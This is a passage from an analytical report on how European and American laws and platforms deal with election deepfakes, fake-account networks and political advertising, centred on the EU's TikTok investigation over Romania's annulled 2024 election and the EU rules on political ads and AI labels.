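Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the videos carried no notice that they contained AI material. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. Leaving out the notice was not necessarily illegal, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the omissions to the patchwork of state laws.

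The midterms therefore suggest that most campaigns will not label AI material voluntarily. They do not show that the unlabelled ads misled many people, since an AI-made picture of an empty factory deceives nobody about a candidate. Lawmakers would learn more from a count that separated fabricated speech from AI-made scenery than from the spending total.

### Three test cases

The labelled parody is the easiest case in France, where the Constitutional Council has excluded parodies from the law. In Poland, a judge would have to decide whether a joke counts as untrue information, and the *Brzeziński* judgment would support the satirist. The Harris video's label would not have met the requirements of California's AB 2839. Challengers of Minnesota's law say it has no exemption for parody, so the outcome there would depend largely on how realistic a judge considered the fake.

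Suppose that at 9 p.m. the night before a vote, an anonymous account posts a fabricated recording of a candidate confessing to bribery. The candidate applies to a court at 10 p.m., and the polls close at 8 p.m. the next day. The Polish deadline would expire two hours after the polls closed, and the French deadline a day later. A judge could rule sooner, but only on thin evidence. The candidate's denial would not prove that the recording was fake, and a rushed forensic test might be wrong. A guilty candidate would make the same application if a real recording surfaced that night.

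Each law would also be hard to use against the confession. A French judge could not act if ordinary people were spreading it on their own. A Polish order would have little effect on an operator nobody can identify. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits, but damages would come months later and would not deter someone abroad. Even AB 2655 gave platforms up to 72 hours to remove reported content. The candidate's best hope is probably to deny the confession quickly and persuade news organisations and platforms to check it that night.

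None of these laws covers the third case, in which 10,000 fake accounts push a true story about a candidate's unpaid taxes. The French law comes closest because it addresses massive and automated spreading, but it does not apply to a true story. The Polish law requires untrue information, and the American deepfake laws require fabricated sound or images.

| Law | What it targets | Labelled parody | Fabricated confession the night before | True story from 10,000 fake accounts |
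|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | False content and artificial spreading together | Exempt | Covered only if plainly false and artificially spread | Not covered |
| Poland, 24-hour procedure | False content | Up to the judge | Covered, but the order may come too late | Not covered |
| California, AB 2839 (struck down) | Fabricated audio or video | Legal only with the prescribed label | Covered, mainly through later lawsuits | Not covered |
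| Minnesota, 2023 | Realistic deepfakes of real people | Unclear | Covered, mainly through later prosecution | Not covered |

This gap is serious because an AI swarm can rely entirely on true stories. An older California law does address how content is spread. Since 2019, it has banned using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about the bot's artificial identity. It could apply to the 10,000 accounts if software runs them, but not if paid staff do.

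A law that regulates how a claim is spread doesn't require officials to judge whether the claim is true, but it still affects speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and people who criticise powerful neighbours or employers often have good reasons to hide their names. A workable rule would have to distinguish one person using a pseudonym from one operator posing as thousands of people. It should also require the removal of the fake accounts but not the story, so that the newspaper that uncovered the unpaid taxes can keep publishing its article and real voters can keep sharing it.

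## Platform duties under the EU Digital Services Act: the TikTok case

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how large platforms work as well as how they handle illegal posts, so it can apply when 10,000 fake accounts push a true story to voters. The French, Polish and American laws on false or synthetic content do not cover that case. Since December 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been investigating under the Act whether TikTok did enough to address the risks to Romania's annulled presidential election. After almost two years, it has not reached a decision.

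### What the Act requires

The Digital Services Act leaves it to other laws, many of them national, to determine which content is illegal, and does not itself ban falsehood. A platform is generally liable for an illegal post only if it knows about the post and fails to act. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) describes a layered system in which duties depend on a service's type and size. The heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework* lists Amazon's shop, Booking.com and Google Maps among these, as well as social networks. The Commission added TikTok in April 2023.

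Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Independent auditors check their compliance. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data, and gives a wider group access to data that is already public. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

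If a platform promotes any video that attracts hundreds of comments within an hour, an influence operator can buy those comments to get a video promoted. The platform should identify this weakness under Article 34 and fix it under Article 35, perhaps by giving less weight to comments from new accounts. It can do this without deciding whether the video is true. But the platform might find it cheaper to delete political videos that look doubtful, and the requirement that measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" does not clearly define when deletion goes too far.

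The Commission published guidelines on election risks in March 2024, before the European Parliament elections. They are not binding, but they indicate what the Commission expects. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* points to two passages that matter for Romania. The first lists impersonation, fake engagement and coordinated inauthentic behaviour as significant risks. Under the second, platforms that prohibit political advertising should have an effective way to enforce the ban.

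Companies that sign a voluntary code on disinformation make further commitments on matters such as fact-checking, advertising revenue and regular reporting. In 2025 the Commission made the code part of the Act's framework, so auditors can check whether signatories keep those commitments. TikTok has signed the code, and X left it in 2023.

### The investigation of TikTok

The European Commission asked about the right problem more than seven weeks before the first round of the Romanian election. On 2 October 2024, it requested information from TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube about how their recommender systems affected elections. It sent TikTok another request on 29 November, five days after Georgescu's surprise result, with a deadline of 13 December. The Constitutional Court annulled the election a week before that deadline.

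On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about risks to national elections held in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. Such an order is needed because banning fake accounts also removes their posts from view, so a platform that removes those accounts quickly could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) covers whether coordinated or automated accounts could manipulate TikTok's recommender system, and how TikTok handled political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the languages and regional features of national elections. It relied partly on the intelligence notes that the Romanian judges had used, but it also had TikTok's risk assessments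 and internal documents, and it can demand access to the algorithms. It may therefore be the only public body able to establish how much fake engagement increased the reach of Georgescu's videos.

Outsiders could not establish this. The best outside evidence in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), an analysis for the research group DSA Observatory, is an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness. TikTok's "For You" feed showed its test users far more content favouring Georgescu than favouring his rival Lasconi. But the feed would also do this if real people watched more of his videos.

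The annual audit was of little use to voters either, because it depended on the Commission's unfinished proceedings against TikTok. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, declined to give an opinion on the company's 2024 risk assessment because it did not know what benchmarks the Commission was applying in those proceedings, and the Commission had not published any.

In January 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that the Commission was still collecting facts and data. The two members called the pace "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). On 8 October 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok and that other European elections might supply more. This is the case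 from December 2024, although DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) presents it almost as a new investigation.

### What TikTok removed

TikTok's running updates, *Continuing to protect the integrity of TikTok during Romanian elections* (2024), describe six covert networks aimed at Romanians.

| Accounts | Run from | What they promoted | When TikTok announced the removal |
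|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Romania | Criticism of the government | September 2024 |
| 78 | Romania | Georgescu | 6 December |
| 12 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent | 6 December |
| 21 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberals | 17 December |
| 68 | Moldova | The Social Democrats | 17 December |
| 27,217 | Turkey | Mainly the far-right party AUR, and Georgescu to a smaller extent | 4,453 on 17 December, the rest on 7 January 2025 |

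On the day of the annulment, TikTok knew of only one network focused on Georgescu, and its 78 accounts had 1,781 followers in total. After the court ruled, the company announced the removal of more than 99 percent of the accounts in the table.

The largest network was close in size to the Romanian intelligence services' figure of 25,000 accounts, and it posted comments rather than videos, which fits the prosecutor general's description. But TikTok says it mainly promoted AUR, whose leader, George Simion, was running against Georgescu. Nobody has shown that these were the accounts the authorities meant. If they were, most of the automated activity was meant to help one of Georgescu's rivals. TikTok concluded that an unknown buyer in an unknown location had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments.

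Most of the fake activity on TikTok belonged to no identified network. According to VSquare's tally of the company's figures, TikTok blocked or removed 63.8 million fake likes and deleted 266,000 fake accounts in Romania from September to December 2024. At the price VSquare found, €236 per 100,000, the likes would have cost about €150,000. Some presumably had nothing to do with politics. TikTok (2024) explains that people also exploit elections to make money, because the subject attracts attention.

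These totals do not show what share of the fake activity TikTok caught. One small test comes from Democracy Reporting International, which sent TikTok a list of 48 suspicious accounts and 49 political advertisements that had reached 300,000 users despite TikTok's ban on such advertising. By the next day the company had removed all the advertisements and 42 of the accounts, so it could evidently recognise the violations once somebody pointed them out.

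TikTok has since improved how it detects and labels political accounts, according to von der Leyen's reply. In March 2025, Romania's telecoms regulator ran a stress test with platforms, authorities and civil society groups. Problems persisted in the May rerun. Among the 323 suspect accounts DRI found, those supporting Georgescu collected almost 1.2 million likes, although he was no longer a candidate. According to *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff*, the London company Refute reported about 32,500 videos with slogans for Simion or Georgescu, many of them coordinated duplicates and some AI-generated. Refute sells protection against disinformation, so its estimate needs independent confirmation.

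### The advertising archive and the fine on X

The Commission has made more progress on transparency. In May 2025 it provisionally found that TikTok's public archive of advertisements broke the Act (Lacourt, *European Commission preliminarily findings*, 2025). That December it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show each advertisement as users saw it, add it to the archive within 24 hours, and disclose the advertiser's targeting choices and the age group, gender and country of the people reached (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). The commitments last five years (MLex, *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal*, 2026).

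A better archive would help researchers find political advertisements that evade TikTok's ban. But it would not have exposed the Romanian influencers, because they were paid outside the advertising system and did not declare the payments.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. X sold the checkmark without properly confirming who held the account. Poland's regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Act does not require platforms to verify their users but forbids them to mislead people into thinking they have.

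The finding on researchers matters most for elections. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that the obstacles X put in researchers' way undermined research into several systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X proposed to correct its breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still trying to overturn the fine in court.

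The decision did not require anyone to judge a political post or settle whether X had reduced election risks properly. A separate part of the X case, on information manipulation and the usefulness of Community Notes, covers that question.

### Three elections and too little data

*How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, published by the DSA Observatory, compares Romania's 2024 presidential election, Germany's federal election of February 2025 and Poland's presidential election of May 2025. Its author, Quaritsch, calls the picture "sobering". Platforms said they had effective measures against most of the risks they had identified, while journalists and civil society groups kept finding failures.

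In Germany, political profiles reportedly lacked election labels, Facebook carried political advertisements with falsehoods and hate speech, and researchers suspected that X's algorithm favoured some candidates. In Poland, accounts impersonated candidates, TikTok videos alleging election fraud drew millions of views, and a foreign campaign apparently bought advertisements on Facebook.

Quaritsch finds that the companies' risk reports cover misinformation extensively but give too little attention to political advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, and large differences in how many people each candidate reaches. Romania's election involved all three. Some of these risks may grow because Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in October 2025. A candidate whom the algorithm shows to few people can no longer buy political advertisements from those companies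 to reach more, while a rival's secretly paid influencers still look like ordinary users.

The Act does not require platforms to give candidates equal reach, and a fair rule of that kind would be hard to write. A platform would have to decide whether a candidate with 5 percent in the polls deserves as much attention as the prime minister, and what to do if viewers skip one candidate's videos. Publishing each candidate's reach during the campaign would be safer, because voters and rivals could see an unusual surge without anyone having to suppress it.

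Outsiders lack the data to tell an occasional mistake from an inadequate system, so Quaritsch does not conclude that the platforms broke the law. X continued to refuse researchers' requests for election data after losing in court. When Albert wrote in December 2024, TikTok had only just released its risk assessment for 2023 and had not yet published the one for 2024. Researchers watching Romania's vote therefore could not compare TikTok's plans with what it did.

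### Why enforcement comes after the vote

An election campaign lasts weeks, and the Commission's cases take years.

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | Fined in December 2025 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | February 2024 | Binding commitments accepted in December 2025 |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in the For You feed | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
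| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in December 2026 |
| TikTok: elections | December 2024 | Gathering evidence |

The Act sets no deadline for ending an investigation, and the company has a right to see the file and reply. These rules protect TikTok from the kind of hurried judgment that Georgescu received. The Commission can also order interim measures, but changing a country's main video feed days before a vote would be very risky, because voters might reasonably see the order itself as interference.

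The missing benchmarks cause a less defensible delay. Officials can show fairly easily that an archive omits advertisements, but they have more trouble proving that a company's defences against manipulation were not "effective" when nobody has defined how well they should work. Enforcement priorities also matter. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (Sarah K, 2026), deals mainly with children's safety and addictive design.

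Two recent findings may still help. On 6 November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the harm from showing people one video after another about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, 2026). This case concerns mental health, but it involves the same feed as the election case and, as Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, rests on the same articles, 34 and 35. On 3 December the Commission criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An operator could also use such accounts in an election.

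The Commission announced the European Democracy Shield in November 2025, partly to speed up responses to influence operations. The Shield is a programme, not a law. It includes a protocol for coordinating authorities when a large operation appears, a European Centre for Democratic Resilience where governments can share warnings, and a network of fact-checkers. Some critics consider it too weak because governments join the centre voluntarily and the programme gives nobody new power over platforms. Others fear that officials and publicly supported fact-checkers will gain influence over political debate.

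The programme's faster warnings will not help much if platforms ignore them. But if platforms obey them, officials could get posts removed without a formal decision that anyone can challenge. Authorities should therefore publish every request they make to a platform, either before the vote or soon after it, and say which rule the material broke. Moldova's agencies failed to do this in 2025.

### The dispute over censorship

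The most prominent critics of the Digital Services Act are American. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan, subpoenaed technology companies for their correspondence with European officials. Committee staff reported the results in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). In its summary, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the committee alleges that the European Commission has used more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms into changing their rules worldwide.

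The second report accuses the Commission of pressing platforms to restrict political speech before elections in countries including Romania, Slovakia and Moldova. The Commission dismisses the allegations as "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). Moldova is not in the EU, so the Act does not apply there and any pressure would have had to be informal. House Judiciary Committee Democrats replied to the first report in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the Act's rules on illegal content to American laws on copyright and child sexual abuse material. That comparison is fair for illegal content but does not answer the complaint about lawful speech.

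The US government has gone beyond criticism. In December 2025 it barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. Punitive measures against officials who enforce their own laws are a sign of how severe the dispute has become, according to an analysis from the University of Luxembourg. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Act (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The US government has also joined X's legal challenge to its fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

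Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*, ask whether the pressure will ease after the midterms. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Jordan's party will lose the power to issue the committee's subpoenas. Jordan will lead the House Republicans instead. But trade measures, visa bans and court interventions come from the president's administration, which the midterms did not replace.

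The core of the critics' argument is sound. A company can be fined up to 6 percent of its turnover for removing too little, whereas removing too much mostly annoys the people it silences, so its lawyers will prefer to delete when the duty is vague. If the company uses one set of rules worldwide, it may then apply that choice to Americans too.

Defenders of the Act answer that it also limits what platforms may remove. A platform must normally give users a statement of reasons when it takes down their posts or suspends their accounts. Users can appeal to the platform free of charge, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court. Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must assess, so in principle the Commission could penalise a company for excessive removals. Most American users have no comparable safeguards. But these safeguards work slowly,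 which is a problem for a candidate whose video is removed on the Friday before a vote.

The removal figures partly support each side. TikTok told the Commission that it had removed over 45,000 pieces of alleged misinformation before the 2024 European elections, on subjects including migration and climate change, according to a committee finding reported by the Irish news site Gript. Much of this content was probably lawful, because false statements usually are. But the subjects do not show whether the posts were honest opinions, since a post about migration could contain a fabricated quotation. The figure also does not show that the Act caused the removals. TikTok's own rules prohibit election misinformation, and the company says it removed 99.2 percent of such content in the second quarter of 2024 before anyone reported it.

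In Romania, TikTok removed more than 5,500 pieces of election content for misinformation, harassment or hate speech between late October and mid-December 2024. Over roughly the same period, it deleted hundreds of thousands of fake accounts. Most of its enforcement therefore targeted deceptive behaviour, as defenders of the Act would hope.

Neither figure measures how often TikTok was wrong. In its Romanian updates, TikTok does not say how many people appealed or how many posts and accounts it restored. A high rate of successful appeals would support the critics more strongly than a low rate would support the defenders, because many people never appeal. Platforms should publish these numbers for each election, along with the results of an independent check of a random sample of unchallenged removals.

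The Commission has not issued a decision on elections, and Quaritsch cites this to answer the charge that Brussels interferes in votes. This shows that no platform has yet been punished over an election, but it does not refute the critics either, because the committee's complaint is about private pressure. Such pressure works best while the rules are unclear and a fine remains possible. If the Commission published a decision with precise benchmarks, it would have less informal influence, and companies would know what they need not remove.

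### Fake accounts and the people behind them

Removing fake accounts restricts speech less than removing false posts. A platform that deletes a post because it is false silences its author and takes a side in an argument. Deleting 27,217 fake commenter accounts silences at most the few people behind them, who can still speak under their own accounts, and anyone who believes the message can still post it. Action against fake accounts can also be politically neutral. The six Romanian networks that TikTok acted against promoted, between them, a nationalist independent, a former deputy head of NATO, both main governing parties and a far-right opposition party.

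This advantage disappears when the platform mistakes real people for fake ones. Suppose a detector scans 8.1 million Romanian accounts, of which 30,000 are fake. If it catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags only one real account in 200, it will flag 28,500 fake accounts and about 40,000 real ones. Platforms can reduce such errors by combining several signals and having people review doubtful cases, but review takes time, which is short before a vote. An automatic ban in the last week of a campaign can silence someone until the campaign is over.

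Coordination among real people is an even harder case. Albert describes how Georgescu's Telegram network gave thousands of volunteers material to post and told them to personalise it first so that filters would not recognise it as repetitive. This resembles both an influence operation and a modern campaign handing out leaflets. Unless the volunteers lied about who they were or hid payments, a platform that banned them would be punishing political organisation. Telegram had no duty to assess the risk because it was not on the list of very large platforms.

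Demoting a post is milder than deleting it, but it can do similar damage when people find almost everything through a feed, and the author may not notice. The Act treats demotion as a restriction that normally requires a statement of reasons, which is a valuable protection. A general change to ranking, such as ignoring likes from accounts created that week, applies equally to everyone and is easier to defend.

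AI personas weaken the case for relying on account removals. The largest network on TikTok was crude, with about three followers per account and comments bought from a commercial seller. A swarm of AI personas would show few of these signs. To catch it, a platform would have to broaden its definition of suspicious behaviour, which would flag more genuine users who behave unusually, such as those who are shy, new or foreign.

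Identity checks for everyone would make a swarm much more expensive, but the Act is right not to require them, because anyone who obtained the records could unmask people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The Commission's suggestion that Meta verify advertisers is a better model because it identifies people who pay for reach and leaves other speakers anonymous. To counter personas that buy no advertising, a platform could give unverified accounts less weight when it measures which posts are popular. Anonymous users could still post, and others could still find and share their posts, but likes from anonymous users would do less to push a video into millions of feeds. This would disadvantage honest anonymous users, though less than losing their accounts would.

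## The EU rules on political advertising and AI labels

EU Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, requires people who pay to spread political messages to identify themselves and exempts unpaid speakers. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU around the same time, so the regulation has covered very little declared advertising on their platforms. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required labels on deepfakes and some other synthetic content.

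### What the regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) treats a paid message as political advertising if it comes from a party, candidate, minister or other political actor, unless it is purely private or commercial. It also covers paid messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or the making of a law. A charity that pays to promote a video urging parliament to ban a pesticide is therefore a political advertiser, even when no election is approaching. The labelling duties apply to an influencer who takes money for a political post, but not to ordinary unpaid posts.

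Publishers must label each advertisement as political and name the sponsor, along with anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice gives the price and shows whether the money came from inside the EU. Very large platforms must keep every political advertisement in a public archive for seven years after it last ran, and connect that archive to a single European one. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot of the European archive opened on 12 October 2026, and that using it is voluntary until the official launch, which has no date.

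A company may use personal data to decide who sees an online political advertisement only if it collected the data from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even then, it may not use sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health, to profile them. The same limits apply to the software that platforms use to predict which users will respond to an advertisement.

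In the three months before a vote, companies may sell advertising about it only to EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote, and EU organisations not controlled from outside the Union. Companies rely on what sponsors declare about themselves. They must demand a correction if a declaration is obviously wrong, but they don't have to investigate, so a foreign operator with a plausible European name can probably still buy ads.

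### Why Google and Meta withdrew

Google announced its withdrawal from political advertising in the EU in November 2024. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) objected for the company that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, that there was no reliable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that key guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. Its ban on these ads took effect on 6 October 2025.

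Meta's objection is more convincing, because its advertising business depends on predicting who will respond, and few users would probably consent separately to political targeting. Google's difficulty in recognising political advertisements is a weaker reason to ban them, since enforcing a ban also requires recognising them. The regulation also makes sponsors responsible for their declarations and does not require companies to check whether each one is true.

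Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe*, Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, doubts that any company lawyer would accept the risk of such a fine from a small country's regulator. That somewhat overstates the danger, because the authority where a company has its main base takes the lead and the others must ask it to act.

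The Commission responded mainly with guidance, which came late. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* dates the guidelines to 8 October 2025, two days before the rules applied and two days after Meta had left. The Commission maintains that the regulation sets high standards of accountability "while guaranteeing protection of freedom of speech". But it seems to accept that compliance is too difficult, since its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists clearer law and easier compliance among the subjects of a meeting with stakeholders on 4 November 2026.

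### Who lost reach

The withdrawal hurt the biggest advertisers most, and these differed by country. In Germany they were the parties of the centre. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation*, parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group argues that the loss of advertising probably helped shape the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt. It does not test this claim, and the AfD had already won a fifth of the national vote while its rivals were still advertising.

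EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* reports that in Hungary, government-affiliated actors paid for 87 percent of the €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025, or about €1 million a month. According to UTS (2026), journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz consider the withdrawal a net benefit because it disrupted the propaganda of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026, but nobody has shown that the withdrawal contributed to its defeat.

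There is little direct evidence about small parties. Kroeber-Riel argued that affordable digital advertisements are especially valuable to small campaigns, which is plausible, although the claim comes from the company that withdrew them. Campaign groups have a clearer complaint. *TTPA Cheatsheet* (Calabrese, 2026), a guide for civil society organisations, identifies the platforms' policies as the real barrier. The regulation would allow the charity with the pesticide video to run it as a labelled advertisement, but the charity can't buy one from Meta because the company's ban includes "social issue" advertising.

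### Undeclared advertisements and paid influencers

Many advertisers ignored the bans. In January 2026, 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook, and SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta caught 19. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring report by the civil liberties group Liberties, describes how one pro-government movement launched 183 advertisements after the ban and resubmitted rejected ones with small changes. Meta eventually classified 84 percent of the 183 as political, often after they had reached large audiences, but did not effectively stop the movement from advertising again.

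Liberties also describes a Facebook profile created on 30 March 2026 with a Hungarian name and a Russian businessman's photograph. Within days it had spent about €5,000 on at least 34 advertisements against the opposition. Their reported audience of 6.8 million must count many people more than once or include people abroad, since Hungary has fewer than 10 million inhabitants. Even so, the false profile reached many people for little money. Other pages ran advertisements in the style of small opposition parties, which denied any connection and suspected that Fidesz was behind them.

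Researchers found similar failures before Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that at least 2,457 election advertisements got through on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned such advertisements since 2019. The researchers found one offending advertiser on Google, with 15 advertisements. Google verifies each advertiser's identity, while Meta mostly judges each advertisement. After the researchers met Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, so Meta could evidently have acted earlier.

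The evidence about influencers is thinner. Liberties found signs that campaigners had tried to pay small influencers on TikTok, and that a network of fake accounts had manipulated Facebook's recommendations. It concludes that the bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters online. That goes further than the evidence, because payments outside the advertising system leave no public record, and nobody knows how much of the old advertising budget moved there. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), which draws on Lakmusz's work, found that the volume of political advertising on Meta clearly fell. Hungarians therefore saw fewer paid political messages but were less able to find out who was behind those that remained.

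### The AI Act's labelling duties

Article 50 of the AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The EU postponed parts of the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the last grace period for labelling synthetic content ended on 2 December 2026.

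| Duty | Who must comply | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

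The Act is less strict on satire than California's law was, but does not exempt it. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. A line in the closing credits might be enough. This addresses much of the American judge's concern that a compulsory label would ruin the joke, although people will disagree about what is "evidently" satirical. The duties on deployers also do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so an ordinary voter who makes a deepfake at home may not have to disclose it.

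The Hungarian campaign took place before these duties applied, but they would have covered only some of its manipulated content. In October 2025 Fidesz's campaign director posted a realistic AI video of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, saying things about pensions he never said. Article 50 would now require a disclosure. EDMO considers most of the campaign's other AI videos easy to recognise, including one in which the Commission president phones Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. The Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic, so such a video may not need a deepfake label. The Act also does not apply to conventional editing. Fidesz's youth wing cut the start off an opposition politician's sentence, so that he seemed to call for compulsory military service when he had said the opposite.

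### What labels do to belief and sharing

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

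Labels seem to do even less against arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. People may use a label to judge whether a reported fact is reliable but judge an argument on its content. An AI label also doesn't show whether a claim is true, so it can reduce trust in an honest campaign without protecting readers from a persuasive falsehood.

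A hostile operator has no reason to label content and can use a freely available model with its marking function removed. Widespread labelling might even help them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If AI labels work similarly, which the study did not test, voters used to seeing them may trust an unlabelled deepfake more.

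### How far a state may restrict political advertising

The leading European Court of Human Rights case on paid political advertising is *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). By nine votes to eight, the Grand Chamber upheld the British ban on such advertising on television and radio. The group had wanted to broadcast an advertisement that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, and then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared television advertisements rejected it because the group's aims were mainly political.

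The majority gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. It accepted that broadcasting had an especially immediate and powerful effect, and that without the ban wealthy groups could buy a dominant place in public debate. An exception for small campaigners would have encouraged rich ones to set up front organisations. The group could still use print, posters, programmes and the internet. Dissenting judges found this hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling against Norway's similar ban five years earlier.

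Labels, archives and limits on targeting restrict speech much less than the British ban, so they would probably survive a challenge. A state that banned all paid political advertising online would have a harder case. It could argue that online video now affects people as strongly as television did in 2013, and that €5,000 can buy a huge audience for a false identity. But the majority counted the internet among the alternatives that made the British ban tolerable. Low prices also weaken the argument about wealth, because small groups can afford to advertise online. A country that banned both broadcast and online paid political advertising would leave campaigners dependent on unpaid posts, whose reach depends on a platform's algorithm.

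Google and Meta have brought much of the EU close to that position without any parliament voting for it. The Convention binds states, not companies, so the charity could not take Meta to Strasbourg. It could complain that European law drove the companies out, but judges might well reply that the companies chose to leave. The British ban survived largely because legislators had debated it and courts had reviewed it. No public body has examined the companies' bans in that way.

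### Campaigns that buy no advertising

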